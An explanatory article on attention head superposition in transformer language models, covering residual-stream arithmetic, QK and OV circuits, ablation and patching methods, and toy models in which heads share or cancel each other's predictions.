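# Attention head superposition and how it can hide heads that clean up information

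## Attention heads, the residual stream and superposition

Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, consist of layers. Each attention layer contains a small number of attention heads, which carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones. Attention head superposition is the hypothesis that a layer performs more distinct information-moving jobs than it has heads, because each job is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several jobs. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team.

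Some attention heads appear to clean up by removing information that earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. A researcher who studies heads one at a time could easily miss this if several heads share the removal, or if a clean-up head also does other work. So far, researchers have mostly studied sharing and clean-up separately, and the connection between them is inferred rather than measured.

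### The residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each token position. Attention layers alternate with MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, blocks of artificial neurons that process each position on its own), and every layer takes the running vectors as input and adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer it is simply a sum:

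residual stream at position i = embedding of token i + outputs of all heads at i + outputs of all MLPs at i

An unembedding matrix then converts this vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes next-token probabilities from these logits.

The stream does no processing of its own. A head "reads" from it by applying a linear projection to the sum and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Since components can only add to the stream, a vector that one head writes stays there until a later component writes its negative. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions and subspaces.

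The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. But many other components share the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that this shortage of dimensions explains why some heads and neurons seem to delete old information from the stream, a role they call memory management.

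### What one head does

Write x_j for the residual stream at position j, as a row vector. The output of one head at position i is

out_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j W_V W_O

The matrix W_V projects x_j down to the head's own small space, and W_O projects the result back up to the size of the stream. The number A_ij is the attention weight: how much position i draws on position j. For each i these weights are positive and sum to one over position i and the positions before it. (Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, which reverses the order of the matrices.)

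The attention weights come from two further matrices, W_Q and W_K. The head takes the dot product of a query x_i W_Q and a key x_j W_K as a score, then applies a softmax to turn the scores for all j into weights. This part of the head, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product W_V W_O, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes given what it attends to.

A skip-trigram illustrates the separate roles of the QK and OV circuits. It is a rule of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C", for example "keep … in" followed by "mind". The QK circuit makes the current token "in" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit takes "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". Because the OV circuit operates on "keep" alone, it writes the same vector whichever later token attends there, scaled by the attention weight.

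Because of that restriction, Elhage and colleagues point out, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found such errors to be common in one-layer models. A single head cannot represent an arbitrary three-way relation between source, current token and prediction, which is one reason a layer might combine heads.

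The separation into two circuits also makes heads easier to analyse. If a researcher records the attention weights on one run and holds them fixed, each head becomes a linear function of the residual stream. The researcher can then break down the head's output exactly by source position and input component.

### Heads side by side and heads in sequence

Programmers usually implement an attention layer by joining the results of its heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as running each head independently and adding up the outputs. Every head in the layer receives the same input, and the outputs enter the residual stream together, so no head can read another head's output in its own layer. The outputs of two heads can still reinforce or cancel each other when summed, but neither head can adjust to what the other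 did on that particular text.

Heads in later layers receive input that includes everything earlier heads wrote. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head attends by altering the later head's queries (Q-composition) or keys (K-composition). It can also change what the later head writes by altering its values (V-composition). Of the three, V-composition matters most for clean-up.

Let an earlier head have attention pattern A and OV matrix M, and a later head have attention pattern B and OV matrix N. Setting aside layer normalisation, a rescaling that transformers apply before each layer, the earlier head writes y_k = Σ_j A_kj x_j M at position k. The later head reads y_k as part of the stream, so its own output at position i contains the term

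Σ_k B_ik y_k N = Σ_j (BA)_ij x_j MN

This has exactly the form of a single head with attention pattern BA and OV matrix MN, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Clean-up is a special case in which the later head attends only to its own position and N turns the earlier head's output y into −y. The two contributions then add to zero, which removes the earlier head's output from the stream. The later head need not erase anything else, because N can be close to zero on every direction that the earlier head does not use.

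### Three ways to measure a component

Direct logit attribution (DLA) scores a component by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to its output alone. The score measures the component's direct effect on a token's logit and excludes any effect its output has through later components.

In a simplified example with a three-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation, let the unembedding directions be (2, 0, 1) for "basketball" and (0, 1, 1) for "golf". Subtracting the golf direction from the basketball direction gives (2, −1, 0). The dot product of a component's output with this vector is that component's effect on the logit difference.

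| Component | Vector written | Effect on "basketball" minus "golf" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (1.5, 0.5, 3) | 2.5 |
| Head 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 |
| Everything else | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| Sum | (1, 1, 4) | 1.0 |

A difference of 1.0 makes "basketball" about 2.7 times as probable as "golf". The third coordinate raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This is why researchers often prefer the difference between two tokens' logits to a single logit. We can't tell from the table whether Head 2 wrote its vector in response to Head 1.

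An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of neural networks, describes how researchers made this comparison in a real model. They searched for heads that turn an internal "basketball" feature into a higher logit for "basketball" than for "golf". They found many such heads across many layers, and the five strongest were in layers 11, 13 and 14.

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with a neutral value such as its average, and measuring how the predictions change. Unlike DLA, it captures indirect effects, including how later components respond to the change.

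Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run of the model, usually on a different input. Path patching restricts the effect of the change to chosen paths through the model. For example, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ablates a head and lets the effect travel through residual connections and MLPs but not through other attention heads.

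Elhage and colleagues combined these ideas to measure how much V-composition contributes in a two-layer model without MLPs. They ran the model once and saved the attention patterns. On the next run they imposed those patterns, saved each head's output and put zeros into the stream in its place, which left only the direct path from embedding to logits. On each further run they inserted the outputs saved from the run before, which added paths through one more head. The improvement in loss at each step measures the contribution of the longer paths, and the improvement from paths through two heads was small. Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models, so the result is weak evidence about the larger models in which people look for clean-up.

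### Superposition of features

The term superposition comes from work on what the vectors inside a network represent. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a vector space, such as the text being in French or a bracket being open. A space of n dimensions can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular or, in small spaces, not even close to perpendicular.

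*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in very small networks. Each network compressed a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and was trained to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When five features were active all the time, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When most features were zero most of the time, it stored additional features by letting them overlap. A linear network, without the ReLU, never stored features in this overlapping way.

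As an idealised example, suppose five features are represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, it also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. This unwanted overlap is called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every value and setting negative results to zero leaves only the first feature, at 0.69. But if the first and third features are both active with value 1, the same procedure returns zero for both and 0.31 for the second, which is inactive. If each feature is active independently on one input in a hundred, a given pair is active together on only one in ten thousand, so for most purposes representing five features slightly unreliably is more useful than representing two perfectly.

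### What the same thing would mean for heads

In attention head superposition, heads share attention units. An attention unit is one elementary behaviour of attention, which moves particular information between particular kinds of token. Anthropic calls it an attentional feature, while He and colleagues prefer "unit" to avoid confusion with features of the residual stream. Heads are scarce. Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has 12 in each layer, and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B has 32.

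He et al. expect that, if attention superposition is real, a single unit will spread over several heads and a single head will include several units. A layer in superposition also implements more units than it has heads, by using overlapping sets of heads.

A polysemantic head meets only half of this description, because it does several unrelated things in different contexts but may do each of them alone. Successor heads, best known for turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also take part in forming acronyms, copying and "greater than" comparisons. He et al. list these heads as a first piece of evidence for attention superposition. This evidence is weak on its own, because it doesn't show whether other heads share those tasks.

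It can also be hard to establish that a component works alone. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Brian Chen and Chris Olah describe an MLP neuron that responded to three unrelated kinds of text, with no other neuron active to tell them apart, so it seemed to be polysemantic without sharing the work with other neurons. But the model made sensible predictions for each kind, because its output layer combined the neuron's output with other information in the residual stream. The argument is not specific to neurons, so a head that seems to work alone in its layer might be working with a component outside it.

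In plain redundancy, several heads do the same job, and any of them would do it adequately alone. This meets the other half of the definition, since the unit is spread over several heads, but nothing forces it to spread, and the layer gains reliability or strength rather than extra units. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts, reports that many heads often seem to do the same thing on a narrow range of text, and counts this as some evidence for head superposition. Redundancy would produce the same observation, and it would also produce the many basketball heads. The LessWrong post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* has a similar problem, and one of its authors later conceded that polysemantic components, distributed representations and interference are not enough to establish superposition in the strict sense.

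In the ideal case, ablation would distinguish these arrangements. Removing a polysemantic head that works alone eliminates several behaviours completely. Removing one of two redundant heads changes little, and removing both eliminates the behaviour. Under superposition, removing one head partly damages several behaviours, and the damage to each depends on what the other heads are writing at the time. Real heads may well mix these patterns.

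Ordinary feature superposition can also occur inside a single head, when the head has to handle more features than it has dimensions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes a preliminary experiment with 20 features and a five-dimensional head. The head used most of its internal directions for one feature each and put most of the remaining features on its weakest direction, where it could no longer distinguish them. Because this kind of superposition requires only one head, finding it does not show that heads share their work.

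## How a few heads can carry many behaviours: the toy models

The idea of attention head superposition comes from toy models, which are very small transformers, or fragments of transformers, that researchers train on artificial data. The researchers write the rules that generate the data, so they know how many behaviours the heads have to learn, which nobody knows for a real language model.

Three influential toy models lead heads to share behaviours in different ways. In a model from May 2023, several current tokens need different information from the same earlier token. A model from January 2024 compresses five units into two heads by design. In a model by Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe, the right answer depends on two earlier tokens, but each head attends to only one.

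### Different predictions from one source token

Suppose two skip-trigrams start with the same token A. The model should predict D if the current token is B, and E if the current token is C. Anthropic calls such skip-trigrams OV-incoherent, because the right output depends on the current token, which the OV circuit doesn't take as input.

A single head can't implement both rules. Suppose it attends to A with weight a_B when the current token is B, and with weight a_C when the current token is C. Let d and e be the amounts that the OV circuit adds to the logits of D and E when A receives the head's full attention. By attending to A, the head then changes the logit of D minus the logit of E by

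a_B (d − e) when the current token is B

a_C (d − e) when the current token is C

The predictions are all correct only if the first amount is positive and the second is negative. But attention weights are never negative, so the two amounts can't have opposite signs, and at least one prediction is wrong. This causes the "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" errors.

Attending partly to the current token doesn't help either, even though the OV circuit can write different things for B and for C. The attention weights sum to one, so adding A to a context takes weight away from the current token. This would make the push towards D weaker when A is present, but the rule requires it to be stronger. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) attributes the failure to the way a head relates tokens in pairs, and proposes a form of attention with an extra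 term for three tokens at once. Ordinary transformers lack this term, but they have several heads per layer.

With two heads, the layer can write a different mixture of two vectors for each current token. A made-up example adds a third rule, that the current token F after A should lead to G. Head 1 attends to A from B and F, and head 2 attends to A from C and F. When it attends to A, each head adds to the logits of D, E and G. Head 1 adds 2, −2 and 1, and head 2 adds −2, 2 and 1.

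| Current token | Heads attending to A | Logit of D | Logit of E | Logit of G | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Head 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | D |
| C | Head 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | E |
| F | Both | 0 | 0 | 2 | G |

When the current token is F, the two heads' contributions to D and E cancel and their contributions to G add up. Neither head produces G alone. If head 2 is ablated, the model predicts D after F, and if head 1 is ablated, it predicts E. Mathwin and colleagues describe this arrangement in *Gated Attention Blocks*, which proposes an attention layer that keeps each behaviour in one head, and they set the weights of a two-head model by hand to produce it. They compare such heads to an AND gate, since the third prediction needs both of them. Two heads allow three combinations (either one alone, or both), and four heads allow fifteen, so in principle the number of skip-trigrams can grow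 much faster than the number of heads.

Trained heads are less tidy. Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences with certain skip-trigrams occurring more often than chance. When the data contained more incompatible skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the model spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. Anthropic drew a wiring diagram for each model, showing the attending token, the token it attends to and the resulting changes in the logits. The diagrams were easy to read for a few skip-trigrams but soon became too complex as the number grew.

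Mathwin and colleagues repeated the experiment with sequences of 11 tokens and a stricter definition. They counted a skip-trigram as belonging to a single head only if the model still ranked the right completion highest no matter which of the other heads' outputs they zeroed. In a model with four heads and five skip-trigrams, four skip-trigrams each belonged to a single head, and the fifth depended on all four heads. The heads also didn't generally give A their full attention, so the model used a different mechanism from the one in the table, which they did not identify. The amount of sharing evidently varies a lot even within one toy task.

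A model can have more skip-trigrams than heads without needing this kind of sharing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reports that two heads can handle many OV-incoherent skip-trigrams if one head cancels the other whenever A is absent.

The toy models have a single attention layer and no MLP, so the heads have to combine information about earlier tokens with the identity of the current token themselves. In an ordinary transformer, a head could write "A came earlier" to the current position, and the MLP that follows could combine this with the current token's identity to choose between D and E. One head would then be enough for both rules. The toy models also use trivial embeddings, in which tokens have no features in common, so a head can't treat similar tokens alike. For these reasons, heads in a deep model may well face this conflict less often than the toy heads do.

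### Five units in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic described a model with sharing built in. The researchers first gave each of five attention units a fixed, random OV matrix. For every training example, they filled the residual stream with random numbers at several positions and drew a random attention pattern for each unit. Nearly all the entries in the patterns and OV matrices were zero.

Write X for the residual stream, with one row for each position, A_i for the attention pattern of unit i, and W_i for its OV matrix. The unit contributes A_i X W_i, and the correct output is

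target = ReLU( Σ_i A_i X W_i )

The model has to reproduce this output with two heads. The only thing it learns is a mixing matrix M, which has two rows, one per head, and five columns, one per unit. The model receives the five true patterns and combines them into two, and it uses the same matrix to combine the five OV matrices into two:

pattern of head k = Σ_i M_ki A_i

OV matrix of head k = Σ_j M_kj W_j

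Training adjusts M to minimise the mean squared error between the target and the output of the two heads after a ReLU.

Multiplying out the two sums shows what sharing costs. Before the ReLU, the two heads together write

Σ_k ( Σ_i M_ki A_i ) X ( Σ_j M_kj W_j ) = Σ_i Σ_j ( Σ_k M_ki M_kj ) A_i X W_j

The expression Σ_k M_ki M_kj is the dot product of columns i and j of M. Calling these columns m_i and m_j, the output is

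Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) A_i X W_j

This sum has 25 terms. The five with i = j are in the target. The other 20 are cross terms, which combine one unit's pattern with another unit's OV matrix. If unit 1 copies a name from the subject of a sentence and unit 2 copies the tense from the verb, the cross terms between them apply the tense-copying matrix to the subject and the name-copying matrix to the verb.

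The size of each cross term depends on how much its two columns overlap. The model therefore has the same trade-off that Elhage and colleagues found for features. It can represent two units perfectly and drop the other three, or represent more than two with some interference. The mathematics is nearly identical because the dot products between columns play the same role in both models.

If the five columns have length 1 and point 72 degrees apart, the overlaps are the same as in the earlier example of five features on a circle. On an input where only unit 1 attends to anything, the two heads write

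A_1 X ( W_1 + 0.31 W_2 − 0.81 W_3 − 0.81 W_4 + 0.31 W_5 )

The first term is correct and the other four are interference. The interference appears even though units 2 to 5 are inactive, because the OV matrices are fixed weights that act on whatever the heads attend to.

Anthropic plotted the columns of the trained matrix as points in a plane, and the arrangement strongly resembled the geometry in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where features often settle into regular polygons and polyhedra. For five points in a plane, the regular arrangement is a pentagon, which has the 72-degree spacing of the example. The result calls for some caution because this kind of geometry depends on training conditions, and the example covers only one setting, five units in two heads. In its May 2023 notes, Anthropic reports that in some settings toy features form clean shapes only when more features compete for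 the same dimensions or when training lasts longer.

Superposition also depended on sparse OV matrices, and Anthropic tended not to see any signs of it with dense ones. The note doesn't explain why, but the formula suggests a reason. In the earlier work on features, each feature had its own output coordinate, so the ReLU could remove a negative false reading without affecting the true ones. In this model, all five units write to the same vector. If their OV matrices are sparse, they mostly write to different coordinates, so the ReLU can still remove a cross term that is negative where the target is zero. Dense matrices spread every cross term over the same coordinates as the correct output, where the ReLU can't separate the two.

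Interference is only harmful here, whereas in the skip-trigram example it produced the third prediction. Chris Olah similarly observes in Anthropic's May 2023 notes that interference between features always seems harmful, but interference between weights can be constructive. The two models thus illustrate rather different things that go by the same name. The mixing model is closer to feature superposition, because its units exist independently of the heads and outnumber them by construction.

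This model is also further from a real attention layer. A real head computes its attention pattern with a QK circuit and a softmax, while each head in this model receives a weighted sum of finished patterns, whose weights can be negative. If the first column of the pentagon lies along the axis of head 1, the first row of M is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, so head 1 attends with negative weight to the places where units 3 and 4 attend. A softmax can't produce negative attention, so no real head could copy this solution exactly.

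The model also uses the same matrix M for patterns and OV weights, which training in a real transformer would not enforce. With two different matrices, the cross term for units i and j would depend on the overlap between column i of one and column j of the other. Unit 1 could then disturb unit 2 without the reverse being true.

Finally, real units may not have sparse OV matrices. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that appears to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Their best guess is that this is one behaviour that needs many dimensions. Two such units would probably overlap in what they write, which, judging by the toy model, makes superposition less likely.

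### Two heads with opposite preferences

In both of these models, the heads share work because the units outnumber them or compete for one source token. Greenspan and Wynroe's *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* keeps the current token fixed and makes the answer depend on two source tokens together. This is difficult because what a head should copy from one token depends on another token that it isn't attending to. They call the result OV-coherent superposition.

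The tokens are the integers from 0 to 11. In a sequence with a pattern to learn, the last token is 0 and exactly two of the earlier tokens are from 1 to 4. These two are the signal tokens, and they may be equal. The other tokens are noise. Each of the ten possible unordered signal pairs has its own arbitrary completion. For example, a sequence with a 1 and a 4 continues with 3, and one with two 3s continues with 7. The model has one attention layer with two heads of five dimensions each, no MLP and no layer normalisation, and it learned the task perfectly.

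After training, each head gave nearly all of its attention to one signal token, chosen by a fixed ranking. Head 0 attended to 2 if the sequence contained a 2, otherwise to 3, then 4, and finally 1. Head 1 used the reverse ranking (1, 4, 3, 2). A QK circuit can produce such a ranking by giving each token a much higher score than the next, because the softmax then assigns almost all the weight to the highest-scoring token present. Since the rankings are opposite, the two heads together always attend to both signal tokens.

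The order of preference also gives information about the rest of the sequence. If head 0 attends to 3, the sequence can't contain a 2, because the head would attend to the 2 instead. Its OV circuit therefore doesn't need to support the completion for the pair 2 and 3. The following table shows an idealised version of what each head supports.

| Token attended to | Pairs supported by head 0 | Pairs supported by head 1 |
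|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-1 | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 |
| 2 | 2-1, 2-2, 2-3, 2-4 | 2-2 |
| 3 | 3-1, 3-3, 3-4 | 3-2, 3-3 |
| 4 | 4-1, 4-4 | 4-2, 4-3, 4-4 |

In the sequence "3…4 0", head 0 prioritises 3 over 4, so it attends to the 3 and raises the logits for 3-1, 3-3 and 3-4. Head 1 prioritises 4 over 3, so it attends to the 4 and raises the logits for 4-2, 4-3 and 4-4. Both heads raise the logit of the completion for the pair of 3 and 4, so it ends up highest. The other nine pairs work the same way, and in each case both heads raise the logit of exactly one completion.

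Anyone who looked at one head alone would misread this mechanism, since head 0 raises three completions in this example and only one is correct. But it is less clear that the layer does more jobs than it has heads. Head 0 indicates which signal token comes first in a certain order, and head 1 indicates which comes last. Together, these identify any of the ten pairs. Described this way, the layer has two heads doing two jobs, and the count of ten comes from listing every outcome separately.

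The task doesn't force the heads to share either. Greenspan and Wynroe were surprised to find that one head is enough if it has at least four dimensions. Such a head can attend equally to both signal tokens and add up their contributions to each possible answer. For example, each token could add 2 to the score of every mixed pair that contains it and 3 to the score of its pair with itself. The correct pair then always scores highest. For a 3 and a 4, each with half of the attention, the pair 3-4 gets 2, the pairs 3-3 and 4-4 get 1.5, and no other pair gets more than 1. For two 3s, the pair 3-3 gets 3 and the other pairs with a 3 get 2.

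Models with two heads of four or more dimensions still learned the opposite preferences, so training can lead heads to divide up a task that one of them could do alone. A shortage of heads therefore can't be the explanation.

The version with two one-dimensional heads, which also solved the task perfectly, is a better case for real scarcity. One author later argued that this version is less trivial and does depend on the preference orders. However, in some of the post's models with fewer than three dimensions per head, both heads attended to the same tokens to different degrees, which Greenspan and Wynroe found much harder to interpret.

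Ruling out tokens by preference works so well because every sequence has exactly two signal tokens. With three different ones, two heads would leave the middle one unattended. In natural text the number of relevant tokens varies, and a head may spread its attention over several of them. Greenspan and Wynroe say that all-or-nothing attention seems common in real heads, but they didn't measure it. Luger and colleagues still list the frequency of this kind of competition between tokens as an open question. Greenspan and Wynroe also didn't vary how rare the signal tokens were, although rarity makes superposition of features worthwhile.

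They originally hoped to study sharing in a real model, among heads that copy a person's name to the end of a sentence, but found that the task fell awkwardly between a single behaviour and many. They suggest searching real models for pairs of heads with reversed preferences instead.

### Small heads, overlapping pairs and several layers

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports preliminary signs of sharing in a small transformer that was not built to study it. The network had eight heads of eight dimensions each for a task with 12,800 classes, though each sequence required comparing only two. The researchers switched off all heads but one and sharpened its attention, putting more weight on the highest-scoring position. This improved the head's performance on its own. When they sharpened one head and left the others active, the whole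 network often did worse.

Each head's imprecision therefore seems to be matched to the other heads in some way, and superposition is the study's proposed explanation. A simpler possibility is that the output strengths of several redundant heads are balanced against each other, so that making one stronger could upset the balance even with no more units than heads.

Head size also matters because a head with d dimensions can carry at most d numbers from a source position, so a larger piece of information needs several heads. A commenter on *Gated Attention Blocks* used this limit to argue for overlapping superposition. Suppose there are three kinds of information, each too large for one head but small enough for two. Three heads can handle all of them if heads 1 and 2 carry the first kind, heads 2 and 3 the second, and heads 3 and 1 the third. Giving each kind its own pair would take six heads.

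Each unit in this scheme needs two heads, and each head takes part in two units. Three heads form only three units, no more than the number of heads, but four heads form six pairs and twelve form 66. Whether a layer could use so many pairs depends on the information the heads carry. Head 2 has only one OV circuit for both the first and second kinds of information. If the two kinds occupy different directions in the residual stream, the head has to fit both into the same small space. It can do this without confusion only if the two kinds rarely occur together at the same source position and later components can distinguish them from context.

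A head's QK circuit also has limited capacity. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) analyses how many relations between items a layer's queries and keys can represent. Its constructions divide the relations among many small heads, which reduces interference when the items far outnumber the model's dimensions. Heads that are too small can't represent the required pattern at all. The analysis supports giving different relations to different heads, but it doesn't require any relation to be spread over several heads.

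The size of real heads may also reduce the need to share. Luger and colleagues point out that an MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so a neuron with several meanings needs other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write each behaviour along a different direction, which lets later components distinguish the behaviours using only that head's output. A head with 64 or 128 dimensions has much more room for this than a toy head with one or five. Luger and colleagues say it isn't clear that the toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads.

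The same commenter on *Gated Attention Blocks* argues that sharing could extend across layers. Suppose a transformer has two attention layers with n heads each and no MLPs, and that each head can carry one skip-trigram and each pair of heads one more. The 2n heads and n² − n same-layer pairs can then carry n² + n skip-trigrams, or 156 with twelve heads per layer. If the data contain more than that, the model has to start using pairs with one head in each layer. There are n² of these, or 144.

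The exact threshold holds only if each head or pair of heads carries one skip-trigram. Groups of three or more heads could carry additional ones, and the cancelling method from July 2023 can fit a large number into just two heads, so a model might never run out of capacity within a layer. But cross-layer superposition is possible whatever the threshold, because all heads add to the same residual stream. A head in layer 1 and a head in layer 2 can reinforce or cancel each other just as two heads in the same layer can. In January 2024, Anthropic listed building a toy language model with cross-layer superposition among its open problems.

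## When one head cancels another in the same layer

When Anthropic published its first skip-trigram experiment in May 2023, its researchers did not understand the algorithm the trained heads were using. In July, Anthropic's Tom Conerly, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah described an algorithm they had found in a simpler model with two heads. One head always makes the prediction, and the other cancels it unless the first token of the skip-trigram is present. They report zero loss even with many skip-trigrams, which presumably means no loss beyond the randomness of the data.

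The cancelling head looks very much like a clean-up head, but it can't read the output of the head it cancels because both are in the same layer.

### A condition made from two heads

One example uses the skip-trigrams [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5], where each number in brackets is a token. Head 0 attends from the current token to itself and predicts as if [0] had come earlier. It raises the logit of [4] if the current token is [1], and the logit of [5] if it is [2].

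If the context contains [0], head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the negative of head 0's prediction.

Suppose each head changes a logit by 10 when it writes, the vocabulary has 12 tokens, and all other logits are zero. When the current token is [1], the two heads produce these results.

| Context | Head 0 adds to [4] | Head 1 adds to [4] | Logit of [4] | Probability of [4] |
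|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0] came earlier | +10 | 0 | 10 | 99.95% |
| [0] did not come earlier | +10 | −10 | 0 | 8.3% |

The second probability is one in twelve. This is the right answer, because the next token is random when no skip-trigram applies.

The softmax makes head 1's attention depend on whether [0] is present. Suppose its QK circuit gives [0] a score of 20, the current token 10, and every other token 0. In a context of a dozen tokens, head 1 then puts more than 99.99% of its attention on [0] if [0] is present, and more than 99.9% on the current token otherwise.

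When [0] draws attention away from the current token, it weakens whatever the head writes from that token. A single head that promotes [4] therefore fails, because [0] would weaken its effect. Head 1 instead lowers the logit of [4], so weakening its output raises that logit. By itself, head 1 gives [4] a logit of 0 with [0] and −10 without it. Head 0 is needed to add 10 to both values, bringing them to 10 and 0.

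Head 0's contribution depends only on the current token. In a model with trained embeddings, the direct path from the embedding to the logits could make the same contribution, and one head would then be enough for all the skip-trigrams. Anthropic's toy models have trivial embeddings, so a head has to make this contribution instead.

Adding skip-trigrams doesn't require more heads, because head 0's OV circuit is a lookup table from current tokens to completions and head 1's contains the same table with the signs reversed. But it may require larger heads, because an exact table for n current tokens with n different completions needs n dimensions, although a smaller head can approximate it.

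### What each head looks like alone

Head 0 looks faulty when studied alone. It promotes [4] after every [1], although [4] is a likely next token only if [0] came earlier.

Head 1's output is exactly the negative of head 0's in contexts without [0], and zero in contexts with [0]. A researcher who measured its direct effect on the logits could reasonably, but mistakenly, call it a clean-up head. This mistake would be especially easy if [0] were rare, as most words are in natural text, because head 1 would then cancel head 0 in almost every context.

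The only sign of the condition is that head 1 sometimes attends to a token but copies nothing from it. Luger and colleagues acknowledge a similar blind spot in their work on Claude Haiku 3.5. They examined attention one pair of tokens at a time, so they can't detect logic that depends on competition among several source tokens.

A researcher can learn more from ablation if they test both kinds of context. The table below shows the logit of [4] after [1] with one or both heads' outputs set to zero.

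| Heads left active | With [0] earlier | Without [0] | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 0 | Correct in both contexts |
| Head 0 only | 10 | 10 | Predicts [4] after every [1] |
| Head 1 only | 0 | −10 | Misses the skip-trigram and suppresses [4] elsewhere |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Misses the skip-trigram |

On contexts that contain [0], ablating head 1 does no harm, so someone who tested only examples of the skip-trigram would conclude that head 0 implements it alone. On contexts without [0], ablating head 1 exposes an unwanted prediction, just as ablating a clean-up head would. With the numbers above, the average loss on these contexts (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token) rises from about 2.5 to 9.2.

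In *Gated Attention Blocks*, four of five skip-trigrams each belonged to a single head. Head 0 would also pass Mathwin and colleagues' test for every skip-trigram, because the right completion is still the top prediction without head 1, even though the model needs head 1 to avoid false predictions. The four skip-trigrams could therefore still depend on other heads in contexts where the first token is missing.

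Activation patching gives yet another result. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a context with [0], but replaces one head's output with its output from a similar context without [0]. Replacing head 0's output changes nothing, because head 0 adds 10 in both contexts. Replacing head 1's output removes the prediction of [4]. Patching therefore attributes the skip-trigram entirely to head 1, even though head 1 never raises the logit of [4].

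Trained models are harder to interpret than this. Anthropic found that the heads in these models divide up the skip-trigrams rather than separating cleanly into one that predicts and one that cancels.

The July note doesn't give the details, but the heads might swap roles. Head 0 could predict [4] after [1] while head 1 cancels it, and head 1 could predict [5] after [2] while head 0 cancels it. This is possible because QK scores depend on both the current token and the source token, so a head can attend to [0] when the current token is [2] but not when it is [1]. Each head would then add to the relevant completion in some contexts and subtract from it in others. Averaged over equal numbers of both cases, using only contexts without [0], each head's effect on that completion would be zero.

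### Cancelling without reading

Head 1 computes the same prediction as head 0 from the same token, but with the opposite sign. A clean-up head instead reads what an earlier head (the writer head) added to the residual stream.

Let x be the residual stream at the current token before the layer, and let M be head 0's OV matrix. If both heads attend only to the current token, head 0 writes xM and head 1 writes −xM. A clean-up head in a later layer would instead receive x + xM, and its OV matrix would map x to zero and xM to −xM.

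The outputs are identical in the unmodified model, but they differ once someone changes the writer head's output. The next table shows this by comparing a second head that recalculates the prediction from the token with one that reads the writer head's output. Each cell gives the second head's contribution to the logit of [4], followed by the total from both heads.

| Change to the model | Second head recalculates | Second head reads and erases |
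|---|---|---|
| None | −10, total 0 | −10, total 0 |
| Halve the writer's output | −10, total −5 | −5, total 0 |
| Ablate the writer | −10, total −10 | 0, total 0 |
| Remove the writer's output from the second head's input only | −10, total 0 | 0, total 10 |

The change in the last row is a good test because it leaves the writer's output in the stream for every other component. If the second head still writes −10, it was not reading the writer's output. If its contribution shrinks to −6, four of the ten units depended on that output.

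For two heads in the same layer, the result is certain in advance, since there is nothing to remove. (A researcher has to calculate the input without the writer rather than subtract the writer's vector regardless, because subtracting a vector that was never there would add an artificial signal.)

The test is more useful for heads in different layers. A later head can read an earlier head's output, but it can also recalculate the same quantity from the token's embedding, which normally remains in the residual stream. A later head that writes the negative of an earlier head's output is therefore not necessarily cleaning it up.

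The writer might also affect where the later head attends rather than what that head writes, so it makes sense to remove the writer's output from each of the later head's query, key and value inputs separately. Only a change caused by removing it from the value input can show that the later head erases the vector it reads.

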